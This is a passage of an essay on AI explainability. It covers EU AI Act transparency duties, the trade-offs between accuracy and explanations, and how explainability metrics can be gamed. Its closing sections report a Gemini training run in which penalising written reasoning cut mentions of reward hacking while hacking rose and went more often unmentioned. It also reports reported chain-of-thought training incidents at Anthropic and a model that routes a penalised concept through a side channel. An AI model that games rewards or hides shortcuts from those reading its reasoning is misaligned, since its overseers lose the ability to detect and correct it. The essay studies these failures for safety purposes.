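European law already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in AI decisions, as Nussberger and colleagues note. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. Article 13 requires suppliers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 86 lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

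Neither article names a measure of explainability or sets a minimum score. But Article 15 of the Act requires suppliers to state a system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. A hospital comparing two products would therefore find a number for accuracy in both sets of instructions, but perhaps only a description of each product's explanations. A supplier can also meet the duty to explain without using named concepts.

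The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027. Developers have therefore faced less immediate legal pressure to improve explanations than the text of the Act suggests.

Fazelpour points out that, in its framework for managing AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks researchers for guidance on trade-offs between properties such as reliability and interpretability. They can't give precise guidance on such trade-offs when they disagree about how to measure interpretability.

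### Reasons to pay for explanations

Some incentives favour explainability. An explanation can reveal a fault that a developer would otherwise miss, as when Rudin's team found errors in New York's electrical grid data. Concepts can also make faults easier to repair. Koh and colleagues' interventions correct one prediction at a time, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues let people edit the weights that connect concepts to classes, so an edit applies to every later prediction. If a model has learned to recognise an object by its usual background, a user can reduce that background's weight. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' user study, such edits significantly improved performance on new kinds of images, without retraining the model or using data from the new setting.

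When a model will be used on unfamiliar data, explainability can help its developer edit it to improve its accuracy. A comparison on an ordinary test set doesn't measure that gain, because the test photographs resemble the training photographs and nobody edits the model between training and testing.

Some buyers ask for explanations too. Nussberger and colleagues mention doctors who rejected AI systems because they couldn't see how the systems worked, and business executives with similar concerns. For such buyers, a less accurate but more explainable model could be the better product. But they would still need a way to tell a truthful explanation from a merely plausible one.

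Other organisations may prefer a system that nobody can explain. When a US hospital's allocation of Covid-19 vaccines put administrators ahead of frontline staff, officials blamed a "very complex algorithm". The algorithm was actually a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. An explainable model would have made that excuse harder. The officials responsible for a decision may therefore have less reason to want an explainable model than the people affected by the decision.

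There is also a good argument for putting accuracy first. If a more accurate model would save more patients, a doctor who chooses the explainable one needs a reason that matters to those patients. Making errors easier to detect could be such a reason, but only if it prevents more harm than the lost accuracy causes. Nussberger and colleagues describe the opposing worry as "intellectual debt", the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term for relying on answers that nobody understands. A drug that works for unknown reasons may be safe alone but dangerous when combined with another. Hospitals that combine several opaque models could face similar problems, which testing each model's accuracy separately wouldn't reveal.

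### If a metric becomes the target

A standard measure of explainability would help with several of these problems, and would raise r₂ in the economic model. Researchers could compare designs without retraining every earlier one, buyers could write a minimum score into a contract, and regulators could require suppliers to report the score alongside accuracy.

A measure could also go wrong because of Goodhart's law. When people start to aim for a measure, it often stops tracking what they wanted it to measure. Two examples are VLG-CBM's high accuracy with concepts like "bird pizza" and the good intervention curve of Espinosa Zarlenga's black box.

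Adding a leakage score to a training objective could have the same effect. In the earlier example, 101 concepts are unrelated to a yes-or-no label, but the exact score of each contains a weak clue about it. A model without leakage can only guess the label, so its label loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Together, the 101 clues reduce the label loss to roughly 0.07, while the average CTL is 0.03. Both models can keep the concept loss small, so the comparison below leaves it out and adds CTL to the label loss with a weight of 1.

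| | No leakage | 101 weak clues |
|---|---|---|
| Label loss | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| CTL penalty | 0 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.69 | 0.10 |

The leaking model has a clearly lower total, and the developer would need a weight of about 20 on CTL to reverse this. Even then, a code split between two concepts would have a CTL of 0 and a label loss close to 0, so no weight on CTL could rule it out. It is unknown whether ordinary training would produce such a code.

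A measure that pools all the concepts would expose both codes, so a developer can train with one measure and test with another, as long as the second isn't used to train or choose models. This protection weakens if researchers know which measure publication depends on, because they will then drop the designs that do badly on it.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Google's Gemini models provide a measured example of what can happen when training puts pressure on an explanation. Large language models often write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to see how a model reached its answer. In one Gemini training run, a penalty for reward hacking (taking a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does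 not penalise its models' written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

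If the model made 100 hacks at the start and the number grew in line with the signs of hacking, there would be 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning would fall only slightly, from 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned would rise from 11 to 46. A developer who relied on the hacking-related terms would have seen what looked like a large improvement, although hacking had become more common and harder to spot.

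In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. Google takes this as evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the fall. This is a single comparison between small runs, so the size of the effect could be quite different in other models.

Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research describes this as at least the second such incident at the company.

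A concept bottleneck model differs from Gemini in ways that limit the comparison. Gemini can take a shortcut without writing about it, so training could change its written reasoning and leave the shortcut in place. If a concept bottleneck model has no side channel, its answer depends entirely on its concept scores. Training then can't remove a score from the explanation while the label predictor still uses it, and can only change what information the score carries. Developers can also compare concept scores with human labels, whereas nobody has a list of the true reasons for Gemini's answers. The pressure on Gemini's reasoning was accidental, while joint training puts pressure on concept scores by design.

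A model with a side channel is closer to the Gemini case. Suppose a hospital penalised its model for using the concept "female" when deciding who gets a treatment. Training could push the weight on that concept to zero and pass the same information through the side channel's unnamed numbers. The explanation would then look fairer, but the decisions could stay the same.
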